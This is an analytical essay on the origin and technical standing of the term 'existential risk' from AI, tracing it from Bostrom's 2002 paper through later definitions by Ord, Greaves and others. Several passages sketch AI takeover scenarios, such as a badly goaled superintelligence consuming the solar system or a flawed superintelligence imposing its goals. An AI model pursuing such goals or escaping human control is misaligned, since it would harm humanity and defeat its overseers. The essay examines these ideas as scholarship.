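# "Existential risk" from AI: where the term came from and whether it is a recognised technical category

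## Two questions about the term, and five tests

An existential risk, in the usual philosophical sense, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers apply the term to nuclear war, pandemics, natural disasters and artificial intelligence (AI), but the public argument is now mostly about AI. The main worry there is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. People who take the danger seriously think such a system might escape its makers' control and that humanity might never recover.

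People dispute the term as well as the danger. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times report *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) opens with the phrase "existential threat" instead. Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender objected to both phrases. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accused AI companies of using "fearmongering terminology such as 'existential risk.'"

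The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and, in an online post, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Critics disagree about who is behind the term. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, attributes it to company executives who would rather discuss future threats than present harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature, cite authors who see the discussion as a manoeuvre by enthusiasts for human enhancement (transhumanism), technological acceleration and longtermism. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. Longtermists believe that improving the long-run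 future is a key moral priority, so they have an obvious reason to focus on extinction, which would prevent all later generations from existing.

### Origin and standing

These complaints mix up two questions. The first is who coined the term, where, and for what readers, a historical question that old documents can answer. The second is what standing the term has now, which depends on whether and how lawyers, scientists and other people who need exact words use it. Proof that a transhumanist invented "existential risk" would have no bearing on whether a safety engineer can use it today.

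The charge that talk of existential risk is marketing concerns the speakers' motives, which are a separate matter from the term's origin and scientific standing. People who make the charge often go on to claim that the industry made this up, and then that it isn't science, but neither step follows. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, is also suspicious of the companies, but holds that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement. Similarly, a drug company profits when doctors diagnose the disease its pill treats. That is a good reason to check the diagnostic criteria, but it doesn't justify concluding that there are none.

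Signatures from eminent people don't make the term a recognised technical category either. The 2023 statement is 22 words long and contains no definitions, so two people could sign it with quite different events in mind.

A term's origin is still a useful clue to some extent, because the term may carry the assumptions of the people who first needed it, and knowing the origin helps a reader spot them. Ball argues along these lines in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real case against the industry's warnings concerns their framing and not the probabilities. That is a fair thing to investigate, but the term's origin can't settle it without a study of how people use the term.

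### A name from a radio talk

"Big bang" is a technical term in cosmology that had an unpromising start. Kragh (2013), in *What's in a Name*, traced it to a twenty-minute BBC radio talk by the astrophysicist Fred Hoyle on 28 March 1949. Hoyle was defending the steady state theory, in which the universe expands but has no beginning. He used the phrase for the rival idea that all matter came into being at one moment in the remote past, which he called irrational and never accepted. Many books report that he meant to ridicule the idea, but Hoyle denied this and explained that on the radio he had only words to make pictures with.

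The man who coined "big bang" did not believe the theory, and his first audience was the general public. Scientists long mostly ignored the name. Kragh found 34 English-language sources that used it for the origin of the universe before 1965, and 23 of them were popular or general works. George Gamow, the physicist whose theory it came to stand for, disliked it as "a kind of cliché". Newspapers of the 1940s and 1950s generally meant nuclear weapons by the phrase.

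In 1965 physicists recognised faint microwave radiation from all over the sky as a relic of a hot early universe, and most cosmologists gave up the steady state theory. The term "big bang" was slower to catch on. One database lists only 11 scientific papers with "big bang" in the title for 1960 to 1970. Some who used the term meant a singularity, a starting point of infinite density, while others meant the hot phase in which the first atomic nuclei formed. By the end of 2012 the same database held 4,548 papers on the big bang, all but 198 of them from 1990 or later. Some cosmologists still think it is a bad name. In 1993 an astronomy magazine ran a competition to replace it, but the judges preferred none of the 13,099 suggestions.

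Kragh's general observation is that the names of theories and concepts have no official status. No committee decides on them, and the relevant scientists simply take them up or don't. (They didn't take up "lagging core", an early name for the white hole.)

The parallel with "existential risk" is limited. "Big bang" became common after strong evidence for the theory had come in, but nobody can wait for comparable confirmation of human extinction, because no one would survive to report it. The case does show that a term first used in a broadcast can enter textbooks even when half the people involved object to it. Judging whether "existential risk" has become established in a similar way requires some criteria.

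### Hazard and risk

Any such criteria depend on what "risk" means. In ordinary speech, the word covers both a dangerous thing and the chance that it does damage, but safety engineers distinguish the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity.

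*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives an AI example. The hazard is a model with knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the event is someone releasing a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same hazard can pose very different levels of risk, depending on who has access to the model and what safeguards surround it.

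The usual way to put a number on a risk, as Bareis and colleagues note, is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability:

risk = probability × loss

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths has the same expected death toll as one certain death. This calculation is harder to apply to extinction. With some eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all comes to about 8,000 expected deaths, and a longtermist would also count the people who would otherwise have lived later, which increases the loss by an enormous and very uncertain factor. The result then depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that no track record can reliably establish.

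ISO 31000, the international guidelines on risk management, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. The EU's railway agency reproduces this definition in ERA's *Risk*. The EU's AI Act keeps to the engineers' definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, limited to harm from AI. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), economists sometimes use "risk" to mean variability, and financiers use it to mean uncertainty about returns.

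The professions that depend on the word "risk" do not share a single definition of it, yet nobody concludes that it is an amateur's word. Holding "existential risk" to a stricter standard would be unfair.

### The five tests

Since no authority admits words to science, a term's standing has to show in how people use it. Five tests seem reasonable:

1. Definition: the people who use the term share a definition, or at least a few definitions that they can tell apart.
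2. Official use: the term appears in laws, technical standards or official reports.
3. Scholarly use: peer-reviewed research uses it over a long period, and the authors include people who doubt the risk.
4. Specialists' use: researchers in the field, here AI, understand the term and use it.
5. Estimability: there is some way to estimate the risk, or to tie it to things that people can observe.

A term that passes most of these tests is a technical category. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a term that passed only one test would be hard to distinguish from a slogan, and very few terms outside the exact sciences would easily pass all five.

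Definition comes first because the other tests are pointless without it. Suppose two people expect the same future, in which humans survive under the permanent rule of machines. One counts only extinction as existential, and the other counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential. They will report very different probabilities of existential catastrophe, and an onlooker will think they disagree about AI.

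Official use matters because people drafting a law have to settle questions of meaning that they could leave open in conversation. Once a statute defines a word, courts and companies have to work with that definition. This is also the test that lobbying can most easily corrupt. Kayser-Bril complains that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech in September 2023, within months of its publication. A defined term in a statute or standard is better evidence than a speech, which shows that a phrase is in fashion. However, a law may take the danger seriously under another name, which would support the concept but not the term.

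One test is whether doubters use the term in the scholarly literature, because a term used only by believers might just signal membership of a group. Bareis and colleagues, for example, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". They needed the term "existential risk" both to search for the papers and to explain what was wrong with them. Critics' use shows that the term picks out a recognisable idea, but it doesn't validate that idea, just as a historian can use "ascendant" correctly without lending support to astrology. Showing more than that takes research that applies the idea, such as by comparing scenarios or tracing causes.

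The test of specialists' use rules out a term that is popular among philosophers but means little to the people who build AI systems. It's harder to say who the specialists are. Ball quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news coverage, where people inside the industry are treated as the authorities on what AI might do. Knowing how to train a model doesn't obviously qualify someone to forecast what will happen to a civilisation. Still, a category of AI risk that AI researchers could not make sense of would be hard to call technical, so their use of the term is necessary but not sufficient.

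Estimability is the hardest of the five tests. Bareis and colleagues argue that the futures in this literature can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged for plausibility. If the test requires a measured frequency, existential risk from AI fails it, but so do many established risks. The AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, then applies the word to fundamental rights, where the assessment is partly qualitative. KASTEL's *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* sets out to address this puzzle. Chin's method also works without probabilities. It lays out the steps from a hazard to a harm so that people can look for each step and try to block it. A looser version of the test therefore seems right, though a number based only on intuition is not an estimate in the engineer's sense.

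### Well-defined categories with nothing in them

None of the five tests depends on whether AI will destroy humanity, because a category can be well defined even if nothing falls under it.

Astronomers have one, the Torino Scale, which rates the danger from asteroids and comets from 0 to 10. A working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999, according to The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale*. Level 10 is for a collision that is certain and could cause a global climatic catastrophe that "may threaten the future of civilization as we know it", according to LSU Law's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*. The highest rating on record in The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* is a 4, for the asteroid Apophis, which astronomers later lowered to 0. Astronomers have also found more than 90% of the objects large enough to do that kind of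 damage, and none is on a collision course, according to The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*. Nobody considers level 10 unscientific because no object has been assigned to it. Similarly, physicists have a name and a description for white holes, though Kragh notes that they are not believed to exist.

Asteroid risk is easier to estimate than AI risk. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's orbit and know roughly how often large impacts happen, so the Torino Scale easily passes the test of estimability. The comparison shows only that a person who is certain AI could never wipe out humanity can accept "existential risk" as a proper category and say that AI does not belong in it.

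Believing in the danger doesn't settle the matter either, because someone can fear a danger and still think others have described it badly. Chin treats catastrophic harm from AI as a serious subject and models several routes to it, but complains that human extinction from AI is mostly discussed in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms".

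## Where the term "existential risk" was coined

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than the term "existential risk". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that machines would soon outstrip human intelligence and said people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) also took Butler's warning seriously. He described programs that could beat their own programmer at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of play, and advised anyone who starts a machine they can't stop in time to be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design better machines, which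 could design better ones still. Good, quoted in Gizmodo, thought human survival depended on building one early, and called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Writers on human extinction mostly started with nuclear war. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that such a war could prevent all future generations from existing, as well as kill the living. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would end human history. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed a wider range of threats in *The End of the World* (1996) and put the risk of extinction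 at 30% or more.

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy brought the two worries together for readers of Wired magazine. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted researchers to give up some work on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He asked "How high are the extinction risks?", cited Leslie's figure, and then complained that such estimates leave out "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction". The term "extinction risk" was therefore in print by April 2000, and Joy, at least, had noticed that it was too narrow.

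### Bostrom's paper

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a wider term, "existential risk", the following year. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) tried to identify where humanity could go irretrievably wrong on its way to a "posthuman" society, meaning one of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellects and longer lives. He remarked that scholars had done more work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks, a subject he thought they had badly neglected.

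He began by sorting risks according to their scope (the size of the group at risk) and their intensity (how badly each member would fare), with an example for each combination:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |

Bostrom called an outcome "terminal" if it either kills its victims or cripples them permanently, so a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner. He accordingly defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

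This definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. These would be global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom added that "endurable" doesn't mean acceptable. The definition also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which would be terminal for the cities it hit but not for humanity. Bostrom thought existential risks needed their own category chiefly because people normally learn to manage risks by trial and error, which is impossible when an error wipes out humanity.

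Something can be an existential risk in this sense even if the disaster was never possible. Bostrom's first man-made example is the test of the first atomic bomb in 1945, when some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists later showed that it couldn't have. He still counts it because the people who ran the test could not be sure of that, and a decision can only rest on the best estimate available at the time.

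He then divided existential risks into four classes, with names that he took partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- Bangs are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that wipe out intelligent life from Earth.
- Crunches leave people alive but permanently unable to become posthuman, for instance because civilisation has collapsed and earlier generations burned the coal and oil that a recovery would require.
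- Shrieks lead to a posthuman world that contains only a sliver of what would have been possible and desirable, such as one under a permanent and intolerant world government.
- Whimpers are slow. A posthuman civilisation arises, but it evolves until the things people value have all but disappeared.

AI appears in more than one of these categories. The bangs include "badly programmed superintelligence", which Bostrom covered in one short paragraph. Its makers might mistakenly give it the wrong goals, and it might be powerful enough to pursue them anyway. In his example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The shrieks include a flawed superintelligence that takes over and shapes the posthuman world to its faulty goals, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence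 and uses it to impose its own values. Bostrom was unsure how to classify a superintelligence that only held humanity back forever. He thought a war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, as seen in films, was extremely unlikely.

He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, but offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Superintelligence came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that he argued we may be living in. He gave nanotechnology far more space than AI and used it as the example for his most drastic proposal, that a coalition of states might have to attack a country that refused to regulate a technology capable of destroying the biosphere. He wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help with the other dangers, and Good had hoped for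 much the same in 1965.

All this makes it unlikely that AI companies invented the term to advertise their products. Bostrom was mainly worried about tiny self-replicating robots, and he published eight years before DeepMind was founded and thirteen years before OpenAI was. Company executives may well have used the term for their own ends later.

### Other meanings, and "x-risk"

Bostrom explained in a footnote where he got "bangs" and "whimpers", but not where he got "existential". The adjective was already used in theology and philosophy. In *The Courage to Be* (1952), the theologian Paul Tillich wrote about existential anxiety, a person's awareness that they could cease to be. Kierkegaard, whom later existentialists adopted as a forerunner, held that there is no faith without risk. A theologian may well have used the phrase "existential risk" before 2001 to describe that sort of gamble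 with one's own life, but it would have been a different idea.

"Existential threat" has a separate history in the study of international security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde made it a central term of *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a government that presents something as an existential threat is claiming the right to take emergency measures against it. The threat may be to a state, a nation's identity or an economy, not necessarily to humanity as a whole. Newspapers that call AI an "existential threat" are therefore using a phrase with an older and looser meaning than Bostrom's "existential risk", though their writers may have his meaning in mind.

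The origin of the abbreviation "x-risk" is less clear. Bostrom didn't use it in the 2002 paper. It may have come from the X in his grid, but that could also be a coincidence, since X is the obvious way to shorten a word that starts with "ex". LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated AI and extinction, lists "x-risk" as the usual short form and credits Bostrom with the full term. By 2020 the abbreviation was familiar enough for the historian Thomas Moynihan to title a book *X-Risk*.

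### Was it coined outside academia?

Whether people are right to call the term non-academic in origin depends on whether they mean that its author was not an academic, that it first appeared outside an academic publication, or that he was writing for a non-academic community.

Bostrom was an academic, and the paper as first published gives his address as the philosophy department at Yale. He already had articles in the well-established philosophy journals *Mind*, *Erkenntnis* and *Synthese*, mostly on the doomsday argument (an attempt to infer from our place in history that humanity will probably not last long) and similar puzzles about probability.

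Bostrom first presented the paper in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology. On 12 May he announced a "presentable version" on the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for transhumanists. His post, titled *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001), included a spoiler warning for anyone who planned to hear him present the paper again at the Transvision conference in Berlin. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in March 2002.

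Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce started that journal in early 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and the World Transhumanist Association published it until 2004, according to the *Journal History* of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as it is now called. Russell Blackford (2014), a later editor, gives the same account with some pride. The first volumes held one paper each, according to the contents list of the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Those papers include a survey of attitudes to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and a study of daily life among "Jupiter brains".

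The journal's own history says it changed its name from *Journal of Transhumanism* to *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in November 2004, but this is a mistake. Its editor, Mark Walker, announced the new name on 19 July 2001 (Walker 2001), between Bostrom's first talk and the publication of his paper. Four days later, Walker told a reader that the motive was "PR considerations" and that the name had been one of Bostrom's suggestions. Walker had recently given papers at a philosophy congress and carefully avoided the word "transhumanism" in them. When he mentioned it in private afterwards, it was "a real conversation stopper". He thought many academics found it flaky.

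An editor's account of the journal's change of name supports the suspicion that transhumanists dressed up their ideas for academics, but the change doesn't show that the contents were unscholarly. The journal did have referees. Robin Hanson, then its new chief editor and a health policy scholar at Berkeley, wrote in *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism* (Hanson, 1998) that the journal used peer review and hoped to earn a reputation for academic quality. It had published two articles at the time. He asked volunteers for a paragraph on their expertise, including degrees and publications. He was recruiting them from a transhumanist mailing list, so some referees probably shared many of the authors' assumptions.

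Oxford's online repository lists Bostrom's article as peer reviewed. The record is weak evidence by itself, since it dates from 2008 and lists as publisher an institute that took over the journal more than two years after the article came out. Bostrom's acknowledgements are better evidence, because they thank "several anonymous referees". The term seems to have first appeared in a talk to enthusiasts and then in a movement's peer-reviewed journal, which Bostrom had helped to found. Few university departments in 2002 would have given such a publication much weight.

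Bostrom wrote for a mostly non-academic community. His first audiences were nanotechnology enthusiasts and transhumanists, and his classification makes little sense to someone who has no interest in posthumanity. By the time of publication, he also had other readers in mind. The abstract he posted to the mailing list in May 2001 named nanotechnology and machine intelligence as the sources of danger, while the published one also mentions nuclear war, which was already familiar to general readers. He also called for detailed research and public debate. Still, it is reasonable to say, in short, that a philosopher coined the term for fellow transhumanists.

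### Into the universities

Bostrom himself brought the term into a conventional academic journal with "Astronomical Waste", published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003. He argued that a utilitarian should care far more about avoiding existential risks than about speeding up the settlement of space. In a passage that LessWrong quotes, he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. LessWrong traces its interest in the subject to this article.

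Risk researchers took up the subject soon afterwards. Bostrom had cited three articles from the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2002, and in 2007 the journal published Jason Matheny's "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction". Matheny estimated the cost-effectiveness of defending the Earth against asteroids, and argued that preventing extinction could be good value even at very low probabilities if one counts the lives of future people. His title uses "extinction" rather than Bostrom's "existential risk", which suggests that in 2007 the idea was easier to place in a risk journal than the term.

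Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. The contributors covered asteroids, pandemics, nuclear terrorism and AI, among other things. The book's subject is serious harm to civilisation worldwide, with existential risks at the extreme end. It gave the field a respectable publisher, but it didn't show that outsiders had taken up the field, since Ćirković had also published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and had commented on the 2002 paper.

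Eleven years after the first paper, Bostrom published *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) in *Global Policy*, a journal for academics and policymakers and a much more conventional venue. He kept the same central idea, revised his classification, and argued that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value.

Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study existential risks. Oxford closed it in April 2024. By the institute's account, the philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. Neither the founding nor the closure is good evidence for or against the concept, since the founder had coined the term and the closure followed an administrative dispute, though critics can read the closure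 as Oxford distancing itself from the subject.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge is better evidence that the term had spread beyond the mailing lists. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set it up in 2012. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, had written a book about threats to civilisation, and his interest in the subject didn't depend on a transhumanist journal.

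Two histories of existential risk give it different starting points. Moynihan's *X-Risk* traces the idea of human extinction to the Enlightenment, when people began to see it as a natural event with no divine plan behind it. On his account, Bostrom named a concern that was already more than two centuries old. In "Ripples on the Great Sea of Life" (2020), S. J. Beard and Émile Torres accept that the concern is old but argue that a field of study only formed around Bostrom's concept. They divide the field into three waves, the first openly transhumanist, the second longtermist, and the third made up of people who also work in disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The two histories are compatible because Moynihan traces the idea, while Beard and Torres trace the field. If Beard and Torres are right about the third wave, many people who now use the term have no commitment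 to the movement that produced it.

### The argument from ideological origin

Torres has since made a harsher case with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Their 2024 article in the journal *First Monday* introduced the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle of ideologies. Their main target is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less any intellectual task), but the argument also applies to "existential risk". Set out as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

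1. These movements share members, assumptions and an ancestry in twentieth-century eugenics.
2. Someone from the movements defined "existential risk" and built their hopes for a posthuman future into the definition.
3. People from the movements now pay for and carry out much of the work on powerful AI and its safety, and they brought the term with them.
4. So people who use the term today help to spread the ideology, and draw attention away from those whom AI already harms.

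The shared membership is easy to confirm. Bostrom helped found the transhumanist journal, tried out his paper on the Extropians list and later became a leading longtermist. There is also a looser link with eugenics. One of the "crunches" in Bostrom's 2002 paper is "'Dysgenic' pressures", the old eugenic worry that society will decline if its more intellectual members have fewer children. He gave it little weight because IQ scores had been rising and he expected genetic engineering and other technologies to overtake natural selection. Readers can reasonably find its inclusion significant, but it doesn't follow that the other risks on the list, such as nuclear war, descend from eugenics too.

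The premise about the definition is the best supported. In Bostrom's 2002 paper, a crunch is any future in which humans live on but never become posthuman. He wrote that, on his definition, a failure to develop technological civilisation would count as an existential disaster. He would therefore have included a future in which the technology proved too difficult and people lived contented, ordinary lives for another million years, which would surprise most people who worry about extinction. He also considered whether a smooth transition to posthumanity might be "a major existential risk" if it took another eighty years, because almost everyone alive when he wrote would have died by then, but he left the question open.

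But the posthuman hopes are in Bostrom's classification and his examples. His one-sentence definition uses only the word "potential", without specifying what humanity could become. A Catholic bishop could accept that definition and have a very different idea of what would be lost.

The claim about money and staff is partly true. Tallinn, for example, invested early in DeepMind and helped found the Cambridge centre. But that doesn't show how much people like him have shaped the way others use the term now.

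The conclusion is the weakest part, because people often use words without sharing the purposes of those who introduced them. Francis Galton coined "eugenics" and also gave statisticians the word "regression", which he used in his studies of heredity. A student who runs a regression today does not adopt his views about breeding. The fear behind "existential risk" also does not depend on transhumanism. Schell was writing against nuclear weapons. Joy was alarmed by the people who looked forward to merging with machines, and thought their dream of near immortality might be the wrong one to pursue.

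Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that "potential", unlike "regression", implies a view about what is worth having. Anyone who calls a future a drastic loss of potential must have some idea of a better one, and if they don't explain it, readers may assume Bostrom's. This objection holds against people who use the wide definition without explaining "potential", but it is much weaker against someone who uses "existential risk" to mean only that everybody might die.

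## What "existential risk" is taken to mean

An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, so defining the term means deciding which events would be existential catastrophes. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the options and finds no settled answer. The best-known definitions come from a few philosophers, most of them at Oxford, who commented on one another's work. The philosophers agree about the obvious cases, such as an asteroid that kills everyone and leaves nothing intelligent behind, but differ over stranger ones, several of which matter for AI.

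### Extinction or lost potential

Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) suggested that "permanently" might be too strict, since civilisation could lie in ruins for a billion years and then recover, and the collapse would not count as an existential catastrophe. The definition also sets no threshold for "drastically". "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes our distant descendants, whatever their species, but it also includes any intelligent machines we build, which complicates the definition.

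Bostrom's 2002 grid of scope and intensity also had a gap. Ageing affects everyone alive and is fatal, so it looks like an existential risk on the grid. By 2008 Bostrom had added a "transgenerational" scope, for harms to every generation that could come to exist. Torres objected that this puts space and time on the same scale. An inherited mutation might affect one person today and many of that person's descendants, so it is narrow in space but long in time. Torres preferred to measure the two separately, and to call a catastrophe existential only if it is worldwide, terminal and affects all later generations.

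Bostrom's 2013 definition covers risks that threaten either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, where such life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He specified "premature" because extinction is eventually certain, if only when the universe runs down. The word "desirable" makes the definition explicitly involve values. He also replaced his earlier classes of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four plainer ones: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The last three concern humanity's progress towards "technological maturity", roughly the point at which people control nature about as well as possible. The classes no longer mention posthumans, but readers who don't want maximum control over nature may still find them odd.

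Ord gives the shortest definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where existential risks are those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. He doesn't count a new dark age, however terrible, if humanity's potential survives it. Greaves explains that the definition doesn't list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

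The definition covers more than the extinction of human beings. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, an essay on an online forum for effective altruists, quotes Ord as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his argument that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then locking in that state forever would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which could happen without anyone dying or noticing anything wrong.

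### Lost expected value

Ord deliberately left open exactly how the possible futures determine humanity's potential. This becomes a problem when the potential is only partly lost.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes two imaginary tyrannies that take over the world. One uses mass surveillance to make escape impossible, and lasts for thousands of years until a volcanic eruption ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage is done when the regime takes hold, and Bostrom's definition rightly places the catastrophe there. The other tyranny leaves a slight chance of escape, and Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer about it. Not counting it as an existential catastrophe would leave out the kind of event people should try to prevent, but if it is counted and people later escape, the loss wasn't permanent.

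They therefore proposed to count any event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is:

expected value = (probability of future 1 × its value) + (probability of future 2 × its value) + …

Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, tyranny and extinction are worth nothing, and the chance of a free future is 90%. The expected value is then 90. A tyranny with a 1% chance of escape reduces it to 1. If the regime later makes escape impossible, the expected value falls to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call a second existential catastrophe. It is slightly odd to use the same name for losing 89 units and losing one, but their definition depends on the fraction of expected value lost, not the amount.

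If people do escape, the expected value goes back up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a very large rise an existential "eucatastrophe", from Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They suggest the origin of life was one.

Greaves worked out the details. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V<sub>C</sub> > α × (V − V<sub>X</sub>)

V is the expected value of the future as things stand, V<sub>C</sub> is its expected value if C happened, and V<sub>X</sub> is its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The part in brackets is everything humanity stands to lose, and α is the fraction of it that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. With the numbers above and α at 90%, the tyranny reduces expected value by 89 units and the threshold is 81, so it qualifies.

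Defining what it means for an event to cause a loss of value is harder. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used advanced AI to make itself permanent, while the population still hopes to overthrow it. When people find out, their expectations collapse, but the discovery did none of the damage, so the catastrophe was surely the takeover. She therefore adjusts the probabilities only for what an event would cause, not for what it would reveal, an operation called counterfactual imaging. She bases the probabilities on the available evidence, so whether an event counts as a catastrophe can depend on whose evidence is used and at what time.

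She also looked for a precise meaning of "potential" and settled on expected value, though she argues that it is then less confusing to say "expected value". If potential meant the value of the best future still possible, a tyranny with a 1% chance of escape would leave it unchanged. If it meant how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, most tyrannies would not count as a loss of potential, because the trouble with them is that people don't act well. Her preferred definition is an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". "Permanent" excludes a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist fills this century with an astronomical number of tortured people, after which life returns to normal.

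Applying these definitions requires probabilities and values that nobody really has, so despite their apparent precision, they can't be used to calculate whether an event qualifies. They do explain why a nearly hopeless tyranny belongs in the same category as extinction.

### Extinction only

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges Ord's definition but proposes a narrower one for the debate about AI, in which "existential risk" primarily means the risk of extinction. It gives as its reason that people who argue about AI mostly discuss extinction. US law also restricts the term to extinction, and Torres found similar wording in 2015 on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

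An extinction-only definition is attractive because whether anyone is still alive is a question of fact, on which people with very different values could agree. But if people evolved over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct and there would be little to regret. Torres called this the problem of good extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid it in their own extinction-only version by referring to the end of "our descendants". The word "humanity" is not purely biological either. The philosopher Johann Frick, quoted in *‘Humanity’*, describes a future in which the species survives but much of what people mean by "humanity" has gone.

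Swoboda and colleagues' argument from usage is fairly weak. People who mean extinction can say "extinction risk". Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise them to do so wherever it will work, because everyone understands that term and "existential risk" is jargon. If both terms meant extinction risk, there would be no term for the broader category that also includes permanent tyranny and unrecoverable collapse.

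Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the two terms apart. For them "AI extinction risk" refers only to biological extinction, while an existential catastrophe is any of three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent human disempowerment. In symbols:

E = E<sub>bio</sub> ∪ E<sub>civ</sub> ∪ E<sub>agency</sub>

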